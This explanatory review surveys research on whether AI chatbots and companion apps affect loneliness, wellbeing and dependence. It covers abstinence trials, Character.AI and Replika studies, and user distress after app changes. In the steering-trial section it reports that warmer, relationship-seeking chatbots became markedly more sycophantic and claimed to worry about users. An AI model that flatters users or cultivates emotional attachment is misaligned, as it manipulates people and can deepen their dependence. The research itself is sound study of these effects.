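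Researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Of these, 306 agreed to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day, with the length of the break assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Those who kept to the two-week break earned an $80 bonus, and those who kept to the one-day break earned $5.71. The researchers gave the comparison group a one-day break to make the study's purpose harder to guess and to give people less reason to drop out.

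Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also met others in person more often and felt more supported. They reported more social interactions each day, and the gap widened over the two weeks. The average increase in time spent socialising was less certain, though that gap widened too. There was no clear effect on mood, broader wellbeing or hours worked.

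Most of these people were not using ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore can't show that confiding in a chatbot makes people lonely, but it suggests that practical use can displace human contact. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of ringing their mother, for example, misses the chat they would have had with her.

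Some participants said they had turned to people instead of AI, asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues. But only 7.7% of the written comments from the two-week group mentioned this, and 42% described little or no change in their social lives. Others said they had fewer distractions or felt more present in conversation, so the break may have worked partly by getting people off their devices.

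The difference in loneliness was very small, and Dolan notes that the team had planned the trial to detect effects of 0.30 or more. Based on the reported test result, the true effect is plausibly between about 0.01 and 0.19. A trial of this size can only just detect an effect of 0.10, and when a result is barely statistically significant, the true effect is often smaller than the estimate.

A larger share of people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), perhaps because they had less money to gain by staying. If the people who left were becoming less lonely, the one-day group would look lonelier than it was. The researchers also departed from the analysis they had registered in advance. They report that the registered method, adjusted for the dropouts, gave estimates of similar size and in the same direction, which partly answers both objections.

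Participants also knew they were giving up AI, so those who had read that chatbots are bad for social life might have reported an improvement because they expected one. This is less of a concern because reported mood did not improve, as it probably would have if people were just being optimistic. The trial included only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, and those who rely on it most may have refused.

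Two weeks after the break ended, people in the two-week group were still less lonely than those in the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. The lasting difference makes a chance result less likely, though it is hard to explain because participants were free to use AI again. They said they used it less than before, but the ChatGPT records some of them shared showed no clear difference between the groups. Perhaps a few people had got back into the habit of asking a colleague.

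The benefit also did not depend on how many minutes a day people had been using AI, but it was greater among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people build AI more deeply into their routines over time, so removing it changes those routines more. People who signed up early may also differ from later users in ways unrelated to AI.

OpenAI paid part of the participants' fees through a research grant but had no say in the design or the conclusions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows*.

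### Why the trials seem to disagree

| Trial | What it compared | Length | Loneliness | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | Texting a chatbot, texting a fellow student, or writing a one-sentence journal (296 people) | 2 weeks | Fell about 9% with a student, 2% with the chatbot and 2% with the journal | Less negative mood with the chatbot than with the journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games (183 people) | 3 weeks | No significant difference | Replika users wanted company more after one and two weeks, but not after three |
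| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT by text or voice, on different topics (981 people) | 4 weeks | Very slightly lower with voice than text, and higher with personal topics than free choice | Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent, but chose their own level of use |
| Zhao and colleagues | Giving up AI for 14 days or for one (625 people) | 2 weeks | 0.10 standard deviations lower after the longer break | More contact in person, no clear change in mood |

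De Freitas and colleagues found a chatbot about as good as a stranger, while the UBC team found it clearly worse. Both results can be right. In the earlier experiment, the stranger was someone on a website who left after fifteen minutes, so neither the stranger nor the chatbot could become a friend. The UBC students had two weeks to get to know somebody who lived nearby, and over a third exchanged contact details. A chatbot may match a person at pleasant conversation but be unable to offer the friendship that can follow.

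Differences in what the trials changed may explain why people don't get lonelier when they take up a chatbot, yet get less lonely when they give up AI. Participants who talked to Sam or Replika added a few minutes of conversation to their day. The comparison groups could presumably still ask ChatGPT for recipes and help with work, so both groups would have lost any human contact this replaced. Zhao and colleagues removed all AI use at once, from people who had often relied on it for a long time.

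The choice of comparison group also matters. A six-week trial of Flourish, a wellness app for students, produced one of the more encouraging results, but its comparison group had no app. Kirk and colleagues, whose comparison group had a single conversation with the chatbot, found no clear benefit.

Some of the disagreement may arise only because the trials are small. Suppose three weeks with Replika made people lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations, the same amount by which giving up AI reduced loneliness. A simple comparison of two groups as small as Guingrich and Graziano's would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting that harm, or a benefit of the same size. These trials make it unlikely that a few minutes a day with a chatbot greatly changes how lonely the average person is, but they can't distinguish a slight benefit from a slight harm.

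## What happens over a year, and who gains or loses?

People who use chatbots for company over many months tend to be slightly lonelier or less happy than others, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference the chatbots cause. The trials that randomly assigned people to a chatbot mostly lasted a few weeks. The longer studies have mainly looked at people who chose whether to use one, and lonely people are more likely to do so. Findings also differ on whether people with few friends lose the most or gain the most.

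### Lonely people seek out chatbots

In a survey of 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month, 90% reported loneliness, according to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026). Many had probably downloaded Replika because they were already lonely, though it might have made some of them lonely. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions and found that lonelier users had more intimate relationships with their companions. The strength of this link varied with age and how insecure people felt in close relationships.

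Comparing people only at the end of a study can make a helpful chatbot look harmful. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a commentary on the four-week ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI, gives the example of an imaginary participant called Jonny. He starts with a score of 32, the highest possible on an eight-question loneliness scale, and finishes with 22. He has improved a great deal, but he is probably still lonelier than most participants. If he also chatted more than most, his final score makes heavy use look like a cause of loneliness.

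Repeated surveys of the same people reduce this problem. With surveys in January and May, the simplest calculation is:

loneliness in May = *a* × loneliness in January + *b* × chatbot use in January

chatbot use in May = *c* × chatbot use in January + *d* × loneliness in January

If *b* is above zero, chatbot use predicts growing loneliness. If *d* is above zero, loneliness predicts growing use. Both can be true.

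Adjusting for the January score doesn't remove every difference between people, because one questionnaire is an imprecise measure of how lonely someone generally is. A stricter method compares people with their own average, and tests whether they feel lonelier than usual some months after chatting more than usual. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied this method to four rounds of a survey of 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 and over. Greater social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness at the next survey, while loneliness did not predict later internet use. But those people were mostly using the internet to reach other people.

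Even the stricter method can't rule out a cause that changes over time, such as a failing marriage that first leads someone to confide in a chatbot and later leaves them lonelier.

### Four surveys in a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Every four months, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, social use included asking for advice on life decisions and having regular social conversations, as well as seeking companionship. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants had used chatbots socially.

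Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated later used chatbots more, and that people who increased their use later felt more isolated. They measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, they again found that less connected people later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

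Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatting would hardly change it. That is plausible, but a passing mood can also more easily affect the answer to a single question. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. The evidence of harm would be much stronger if both measures had shown it.

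Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and about the same size in each direction. He warned against calling the result a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and keener on chatbots. The researchers checked for some major events, such as moving house, becoming a parent or breaking up with a partner. People tended to feel less connected after a break-up but did not use chatbots more, so break-ups probably don't explain the link, though a slowly worsening depression still might. The results are also somewhat less certain because only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

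*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025), a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, found less sign of lasting harm. At any given time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier, which was in turn linked to lower wellbeing, but the researchers found no such link over time. They suggest that the effects may be short-lived, but the same pattern would appear if ChatGPT had no effect and lonely people asked it more questions. Using ChatGPT for programming did predict falling wellbeing, though not through loneliness. That may have more to do with people's jobs than with the chatbot.

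### Companionship on Character.AI

Most people in these general samples used chatbots socially only occasionally, if at all. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon surveyed 1,131 American adults who were already regular users of Character.AI, a companion platform. Of these, 237 also shared their chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in 2026.

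Only 11.8% of users chose companionship, rather than entertainment, productivity or curiosity, as their main reason for using Character.AI. Their wellbeing was 0.48 points lower than that of other users with the same intensity of use, on what appears to be a seven-point scale covering life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. The 51% who described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" also had lower wellbeing, by 0.32 points, as did users whose chat histories contained a larger share of companionship conversations. Since all three measures gave the same result, it is fairly safe to say that people who used Character.AI for company were worse off than its other users, whatever the reason.

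Intense use in general went with higher wellbeing in the survey, though not in the analysis of chat histories. Besides hours of use, the researchers' intensity score covers how many chatbots someone confides in and whether they are proud to tell people about them. Someone who enjoys writing stories with a dozen characters and likes to talk about it would score high.

Intense use looked worse for people who mainly wanted company. At average intensity, their wellbeing was about 0.4 points lower than other users'. The reported coefficients imply a gap of about 0.7 points at one standard deviation above average intensity and only 0.1 at one standard deviation below. The gap was also large among people who were very willing to reveal personal matters and absent among those who were much less willing. But both patterns appeared only when the researchers defined companionship use by people's main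 reason for using chatbots, which leaves a group of about 130, and not when they defined it by how people described their chatbots.

On Character.AI, more self-disclosure went with lower wellbeing, the opposite of the usual pattern among friends. Confiding in a chatbot might harm people, but the chat histories suggest that people who are already unhappy may confide more. About 61% of the most revealing conversations concerned emotional distress. One user remembered foster parents calling them "bad" and anxiously asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Someone with that history was probably unhappy long before they opened the app.

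### Do people with few friends fare worse?

Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to say that they came to Character.AI for company, and they had lower wellbeing. These findings alone don't show that companionship use harms them most, though Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* comes close to saying so when it reports that such users "felt more lonely" after seeking support from chatbots. An earlier abstract of the paper by Zhang, Zhao, Hancock and their co-authors also described the link between companionship use and low wellbeing as stronger for people without strong human support.

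The final analysis doesn't support this. Companionship users had lower wellbeing by about the same amount whether they had many friends or few. The estimated difference was 0.07 points per standard deviation of network size, with a plausible range from −0.14 to 0.28, so a modest difference in either direction is possible. The study also surveyed people only once, so it couldn't compare how they felt before and after talking to a chatbot.

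Zhang and colleagues found that having more friends was less strongly linked to wellbeing among intense users. They suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of friendship. But the same result also means that more intense use was linked to higher wellbeing, especially among people with few friends. By a rough calculation, each additional standard deviation of intensity was linked to 0.36 more points of wellbeing for someone with a small network and 0.14 for someone with a large one. The survey gives no reason to prefer the more pessimistic interpretation.

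### The same kind of users, a year later

In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using it. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots as some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217.

People who used the chatbots intensely at the first survey were more likely to still be using them a year later. By then they also used them more for companionship and confided in them more than less intense users who had started at the same levels of both. Some users who came for entertainment therefore seem to have gradually begun using them for companionship.

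The researchers then tested whether use at the first survey predicted wellbeing at the second, adjusting for initial wellbeing. They looked for a direct link and an indirect one, in which early use predicted continued use, which was linked to lower wellbeing. They separately tested whether continued use was linked to spending less time with people in person, and whether spending less time with people was linked to lower wellbeing.

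| Kind of use | Direct link from first survey to later wellbeing | Indirect link through continued use | Link between use and time with people at follow-up | Indirect link from follow-up use through time with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.03 | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| Companionship, from users' descriptions | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.02 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.02 |

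Users one standard deviation higher in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each additional standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Researchers multiply these two figures to get the indirect link between intensity and wellbeing, which is −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02 standard deviations. That is a fifth of 0.1, which already counts as too small for most people to notice.

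### Does the chatbot replace time with people?

Zhang and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of displacement. Folk explains his own findings similarly, telling 404 Media that people may talk to AI instead of a person who "would have been a lot more rewarding". In the trial where ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks, they saw more of other people, which also suggests displacement. But in the three-week Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect on relationships.

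The year-long study can't settle the matter, largely because the researchers measured continued use, time with people and later wellbeing at the same time, in the follow-up questionnaire. They didn't ask about time with people in the first questionnaire, so nobody knows whether it fell. A user who became depressed in the tenth month might have stopped seeing friends, chatted more and felt worse, and the results would look the same as displacement.

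To test how much the timing mattered, Zhang and colleagues simulated people's use between the two surveys by blending their first and last answers. Heavier use still went with lower wellbeing, but the link weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. This pattern would fit either use and low wellbeing rising and falling together or a harmful effect that fades quickly. Researchers would need surveys during the year to distinguish between these explanations.

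The abstract also overstates the role of displacement. It attributes the links with lower wellbeing mainly to less time with people, but that path accounts for about −0.02, while −0.05 or −0.06 remains unexplained. The researchers may discount the remainder because it is not statistically significant. Taken at face value, though, the estimates suggest that less time with people explains under a third of the link.

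The study lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they could not be contacted. About 700 of the 743 missing people were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. More than nine in ten of those who could still be contacted came back. However, the people who returned had started out with less intense chatbot use and lower wellbeing than those who did not. The returning group's lower average life satisfaction (4.41 out of 7, compared with 4.99 in the full first sample) therefore doesn't show that users had become less satisfied.

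The researchers corrected for dropout by modelling who came back. The best predictor of returning was how many tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific, which is useful because it probably has little to do with wellbeing. But the correction can't account for what happened after the first survey. If people who found a partner or a better job gave up both Character.AI and paid questionnaires, the study would miss some of those who stopped chatting and felt better.

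### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

Questionnaires depend on people remembering and reporting their feelings accurately. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, instead studied what people had written at the time. They found 3,451 Reddit users who mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep" in a forum about the app, and collected everything these users posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

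For comparison, the team gathered posts from 13,016 people in forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant, and from 17,191 people in general forums about films and cute animals. They matched Replika users with similar people from these groups and calculated:

estimated effect = (change among Replika users) − (change among matched comparison users)

If Replika users and everyone else on Reddit both wrote about loneliness more often in the second year, subtracting the other users' change from the Replika users' change would remove the shared increase.

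After joining a Replika forum, people expressed more emotion and grief, wrote more readably and focused more on other people, but their posts also contained more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. In separate interviews with 15 companion chatbot users, some described gaining social confidence and others relying on the chatbot too much or withdrawing from people.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because people may join a Replika forum when something has just gone wrong in their lives. The researchers paraphrase one post from somebody who was losing friends, living on a fixed income and wondering whether Replika could help. That person might well have written more about loneliness over the next year without ever downloading the app. Matching people on their earlier posts can't fully account for such recent troubles. Some of the "before" year may also include months of chatting,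 since people can use Replika before they first post about it. The comparison also leaves out anybody who tried the app briefly and never wrote about "my Replika".

Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that the effects depend heavily on context.

### Lonely people who seem to benefit

Some studies find benefits rather than harm, particularly among the people who might seem most at risk. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026), a large study of Japanese adults, found that users of AI companions had higher wellbeing and that the link was strongest among very lonely people.

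Older people in Guangzhou, China, show a similar pattern. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over, of whom 168 used AI for companionship. Users scored 1.2 points lower than non-users on the three-question UCLA loneliness scale, which usually runs from 3 to 9. The difference was 1.6 points among people with relatively few human ties and 0.7 among people with relatively many.

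Reverse causation can't easily explain this result, because if lonely older people had turned to AI for comfort, users should have been lonelier than non-users. But the loneliest people may never try AI, because they have no grandchild to show them how or are too low to learn something new, and this would make users less lonely on average even if AI had no effect. Chen and colleagues adjusted for health, living arrangements and digital circumstances, but they surveyed people only once and did not use a random sample. The gap of more than one point on a scale with a six-point range is also far bigger than any chatbot effect in the trials, so differences between the people probably account for much of it.

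Among people in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier, even when they used it equally often. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found something similar among 404 regular users of companion chatbots. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but problematic use, neuroticism and the size of people's social networks did.

Some longer studies also found encouraging results. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a comparison of two groups that started about equally lonely. The group that talked to Replika was less lonely than the other after one, three and five months, even though the other group had access to counselling and mental health events. This is hard to reconcile with the three-week trial that found no benefit from Replika. Participants also knew which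 group they were in, which may have influenced their answers.

A chatbot might also ease someone's loneliness while making them more anxious about social situations. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports three surveys of the same students. Those who felt more supported by chatbots were more anxious about social situations at the next survey, and anxious students later became lonelier. But apart from this link through anxiety, each additional standard deviation of perceived support predicted about 0.9 points less loneliness on an eight-question scale.

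### Could companion chatbots widen social inequality?

In September 2026, three researchers in Singapore, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, argued that companion chatbots could widen the gap between people with strong relationships and people who are isolated, benefiting the first group and harming the second. According to SmarterArticles' summary of their paper, people with strong relationships tend to use a chatbot as a supplement, for instance to prepare for a difficult conversation or cope until a friend is free. Isolated people are more likely to use it as a substitute for human company. They then get less practice with other people and may gradually lose social skills, which makes being with people even harder. The paper builds a model from existing evidence and does not test it with a new experiment.

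The early internet offers a precedent. In 1998, a team led by the psychologist Robert Kraut, who also co-wrote both Character.AI studies, reported small increases in loneliness and depression among new internet users. These effects had largely faded when the team returned to the same households. In a second sample, however, extraverts and people with more social support did better the more they used the internet, while introverts and people with less support did worse. Chatbots could plausibly widen this gap, since lonely people in 1990s chat rooms were at least talking to other people.

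Parts of the argument have good support. Folk and Dunn, like the first Character.AI study, found that less connected people turn to chatbots more. In an experiment by Dunn and colleagues, which the Association for Psychological Science describes, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it than people who used AI for something irrelevant. But rehearsal has this benefit only for people who have somebody to talk to afterwards.

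The claim that isolated people lose more from the same use has much weaker support. On Character.AI, the link between companionship and low wellbeing was about the same for people with small and large social networks. In Guangzhou and Japan, lonely or poorly connected people appeared to gain the most. In Liu and colleagues' survey of 666 Chinese users, when a chatbot met people's psychological needs, lonelier users were more likely to be dependent on it. That would fit the Singapore researchers' model, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant among users of the five named companion platforms.

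Chatbots could still widen the gap in wellbeing between isolated people and others if they harmed every user equally, because isolated people use them more for company. The Character.AI figures suggest this effect would be small. Roughly 15% of users with small networks used it mainly for companionship, against 9% of those with large ones. Even if companionship use caused the entire 0.48-point difference in wellbeing associated with it, the difference in use would add only about 0.03 points to the gap between people with small and large networks, which is already about one point. This rough calculation leaves out people who don't use Character.AI and any erosion of social skills over many years.

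Age and circumstances may partly explain why the studies conflict. Half of the Character.AI users in the follow-up study's first survey were 27 or younger, an age when an evening with a chatbot can easily replace an evening with friends. A widow in Guangzhou who has trouble walking may have had no company to replace. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. But she says researchers still don't know whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who may also be more vulnerable to further isolation.

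## Why do some users want the chatbot more while enjoying it less?

People usually want what they enjoy, but someone can reach for their phone fifty times a day and get little pleasure from it. When Kirk and colleagues gave people a warm, friendly chatbot for a month, its appeal faded. Even so, these people were sadder to part from it and more interested in future AI company than users of a colder chatbot. These effects were modest, and most participants did not come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. People who chose their own companion show signs of much stronger attachment, especially when a company changes it or takes it away.

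### Liking and wanting

Psychologists use "liking" for the pleasure something gives and "wanting" for the pull towards it. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the rat experiments that led them to separate the two. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brain's reward areas never went looking for food, but they still licked their lips when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without any sign that they liked it more. These results contradicted what most researchers believed in the 1980s, that dopamine produced pleasure.

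Some patients with Parkinson's disease crave far more of their dopamine medicine than their doctors prescribe, although they don't like it any more than other patients do.

Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system more reactive to reminders of the drug, so that the person wants the drug more without liking it more. In one ten-year study, people who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high. Robinson and Berridge developed the theory to explain drug addiction, but they now think it may also apply to some compulsive gamblers and binge eaters. Only a minority of people seem vulnerable; even among those who try heroin, only 25–40% become addicted.

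They also distinguish wanting from the distress of withdrawal, since people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended. The chatbot trial measured wanting mostly by how sad people felt when their conversations stopped, so it may have captured some of that distress instead.

### Making a chatbot warmer or colder

Kirk and colleagues needed chatbots that differed in relationship-seeking behaviour and as little else as possible. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and modify. It processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers changed those numbers directly:

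1. They used AI models to write thousands of pairs of replies to the same message. One reply sought a relationship and the other avoided one. If a user mentioned an awful day, the first might claim to have been worrying about them, and the second might list ways to reduce stress.
2. They trained a new list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations at layer 31 made the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.
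3. During each conversation, their software added the vector at a chosen strength, λ:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The trial used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaved as usual, at 1 it was warmest, and at −1 it was cold and formal. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the strength rose, and its replies stayed coherent.

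Instructing a model to be warm or cold would have been easier than steering it, but users can talk a model out of such instructions. When the researchers simulated users who asked a chatbot to act more like a tool or a close friend, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The vector also increased sycophancy, which rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest in tests that went slightly beyond the strengths used in the trial. Some of the warm chatbots' effects may therefore be due to flattery.

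### A month of conversations

The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 participants to one of the five strengths. Half discussed personal and emotional topics and half debated UK policy. Half had a chatbot that could remember earlier conversations, but this memory made little difference to most results. People rated the chatbot after every conversation and answered questions about attachment every week.

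| Outcome | Difference between the two warm and two cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Relying on it between conversations | +2.7 points |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 points |
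| Seeing it as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

All points are on 100-point scales. The warm versions also made people about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, though most still did not believe it.

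In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold ones rose by slightly more. The mood boost from the warm versions also shrank. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on people's judgments of single conversations, which is when a warm chatbot has its greatest advantage.

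Appeal and attachment both peaked when Llama's relationship-seeking was set to a strength of about 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. The typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at 0.28, fairly close to the peak. Relationship-seeking had been increasing since 2023, so if that continued, newer models may have reached or passed the peak.

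The evidence that wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that appeal faded. Every week, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement rose by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the warm versions, but the rise came mainly from the final week, when the conversations and the pay had ended for good. Someone might be sad to lose a pleasant, paid daily routine without craving the chatbot. Sadness at parting is also closer to withdrawal distress than to wanting, by Robinson and Berridge's distinction.

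The question about future companionship is a better measure of wanting, because it is about what people intend to do. The researchers asked it before and after the month, and the warm versions raised people's intentions relative to the cold ones. Discussing emotional topics rather than politics also raised them, by 7.5 points. Among people who had talked to the chatbot only once, neither warmth nor topic made a clear difference a month later.

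At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time and earned them nothing. 44% accepted. The warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some of the goodbyes may have been ordinary politeness, though people were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single conversation.

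This warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. For emotional health, the margin of error rules out a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, making the estimate far more precise than those from the small trials of Replika and Sam. But the result compares warm chatbots with cold ones, not with having no chatbot.

People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent on something more useful. The political group's result is still surprising, since few people would expect daily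 conversations about government policy to improve their mood.

### One extra case per 23 people

The researchers estimated whether each person's liking for the chatbot and sadness at parting from it tended to rise or fall, to see whether individuals came to want it more while liking it less. In 23% of people, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. Both rose in 45%, both fell in 18%, and the other 14% liked the chatbot more but became less sad to leave it.

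The 23% includes anyone whose liking fell and whose sadness rose, however slightly, so it is not the share of people who became dependent. Some people would also show this combination by chance. Liking fell in about 41% of participants and sadness rose in about 68%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% (0.41 × 0.68) would show both. The actual figure was lower because liking and wanting usually moved together.

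The comparison between warm and cold versions is more informative, because the researchers assigned those at random. They express it as the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with the warm versions − risk with the cold versions)

For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more would show the pattern, so the difference in risk was 1 ÷ 23, or about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the other reported figures, this implies that roughly 25% of people with a warm version showed the pattern and 21% of people with a cold one. Out of 23 people, that is about six with a warm version and five with a cold one. The match between this 23 and the 23% of all participants is a coincidence.

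The number needed to harm was 11 for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. The implied rates are about 27% and 18%. This comparison is the closest to real companionship, and the evidence for it is stronger. The estimate of 23 is quite uncertain. Based on the reported test result, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 9 percentage points.

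"Harm" is also a strong word for what the researchers measured. Nobody diagnosed these people with a disorder, and their emotional and social health showed no measurable decline.

### Short, paid conversations

Participants earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing each week, and talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes at set times. The trial therefore couldn't measure the most obvious signs of wanting, such as opening the app unprompted or staying up late to keep talking. It also sampled the general population, so if one person in a hundred became seriously dependent, the averages would hardly change.

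Llama-3.1-70B was much smaller than the leading models even in 2025. The appeal of a model that converses better might fade more slowly, but people might also become more attached to it. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to a month of use or a single conversation, which weakens the comparison between the two. Someone who signs up for 20 sessions may already be keener on chatbots than someone who signs up for one.

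*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) is a smaller study with a longer follow-up. It surveyed 114 people a year after the five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, which had increased attachment but not dependence. Problematic use did not clearly differ between the people assigned to talk to a chatbot about personal matters and those who had used AI as usual. It was rare in both groups, and only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale.

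People who had earlier said they used AI for company or to escape their problems scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale of problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings explained much more of this link than using it often. But Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, and the scale they adapted for problematic use also covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety or helplessness. The two measures would therefore be somewhat linked even if emotional use did no harm.

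### When a companion changes or disappears

Emotional dependence includes distress when the chatbot is unavailable, and companies sometimes reveal this distress unintentionally when they change their apps. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic roleplay over concerns that children might be exposed to it. Companions that had joined in before now said "let's change the subject", according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Many users were distraught. *AI Gossip* (2025) reports that they felt betrayed by both the company and their Replika, and that the company restored some of the features for paying users after an outcry.

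*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a Harvard working paper which found that the share of posts about mental health in Replika's Reddit forum rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%. That share is still small, and it doesn't measure how many users were in distress.

Users could still talk to their companions after the update, but *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* proposes that people grieved because the companion no longer seemed to be the same individual. About half of Replika's users had set theirs as a romantic partner, and a partner who suddenly refuses all intimacy may well seem like someone else.

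People can become attached to a general assistant too. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed access to the older GPT-4o, some users protested that they had lost a friend. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes this and 29 other occasions between 2023 and 2026 when a company changed, restricted or shut down a companion.

They could analyse 19 of these events, using about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before each event and the two weeks after it. Software classified each post by whether it expressed anxiety, loneliness, suicidal thoughts or other distress. The team also tracked forums about films, mental health and Alexa, to account for changes unrelated to companions. After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If one post in 100 had expressed suicidal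 thoughts before, about 1.1 in 100 would afterwards.

The type of change mattered more. Some events took away something users relied on for the relationship, such as the model itself or romantic conversation. Starting from the same level, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts would be 46% higher after one of these events than after a milder change, and the odds that it expressed loneliness would be 35% higher. Loneliness also rose more when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations. Advance notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, but 19 events are too few to rule one out. Do and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their sense of loss.

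These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical change. Unless users lost access completely, the study included an event only if there was a documented negative reaction to it. Upset users are also more likely to post, so a forum can fill with distress even if most users are not upset. The software might also misclassify "they killed my Replika" as a sign that the writer is suicidal. The average rise in suicidal expression is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

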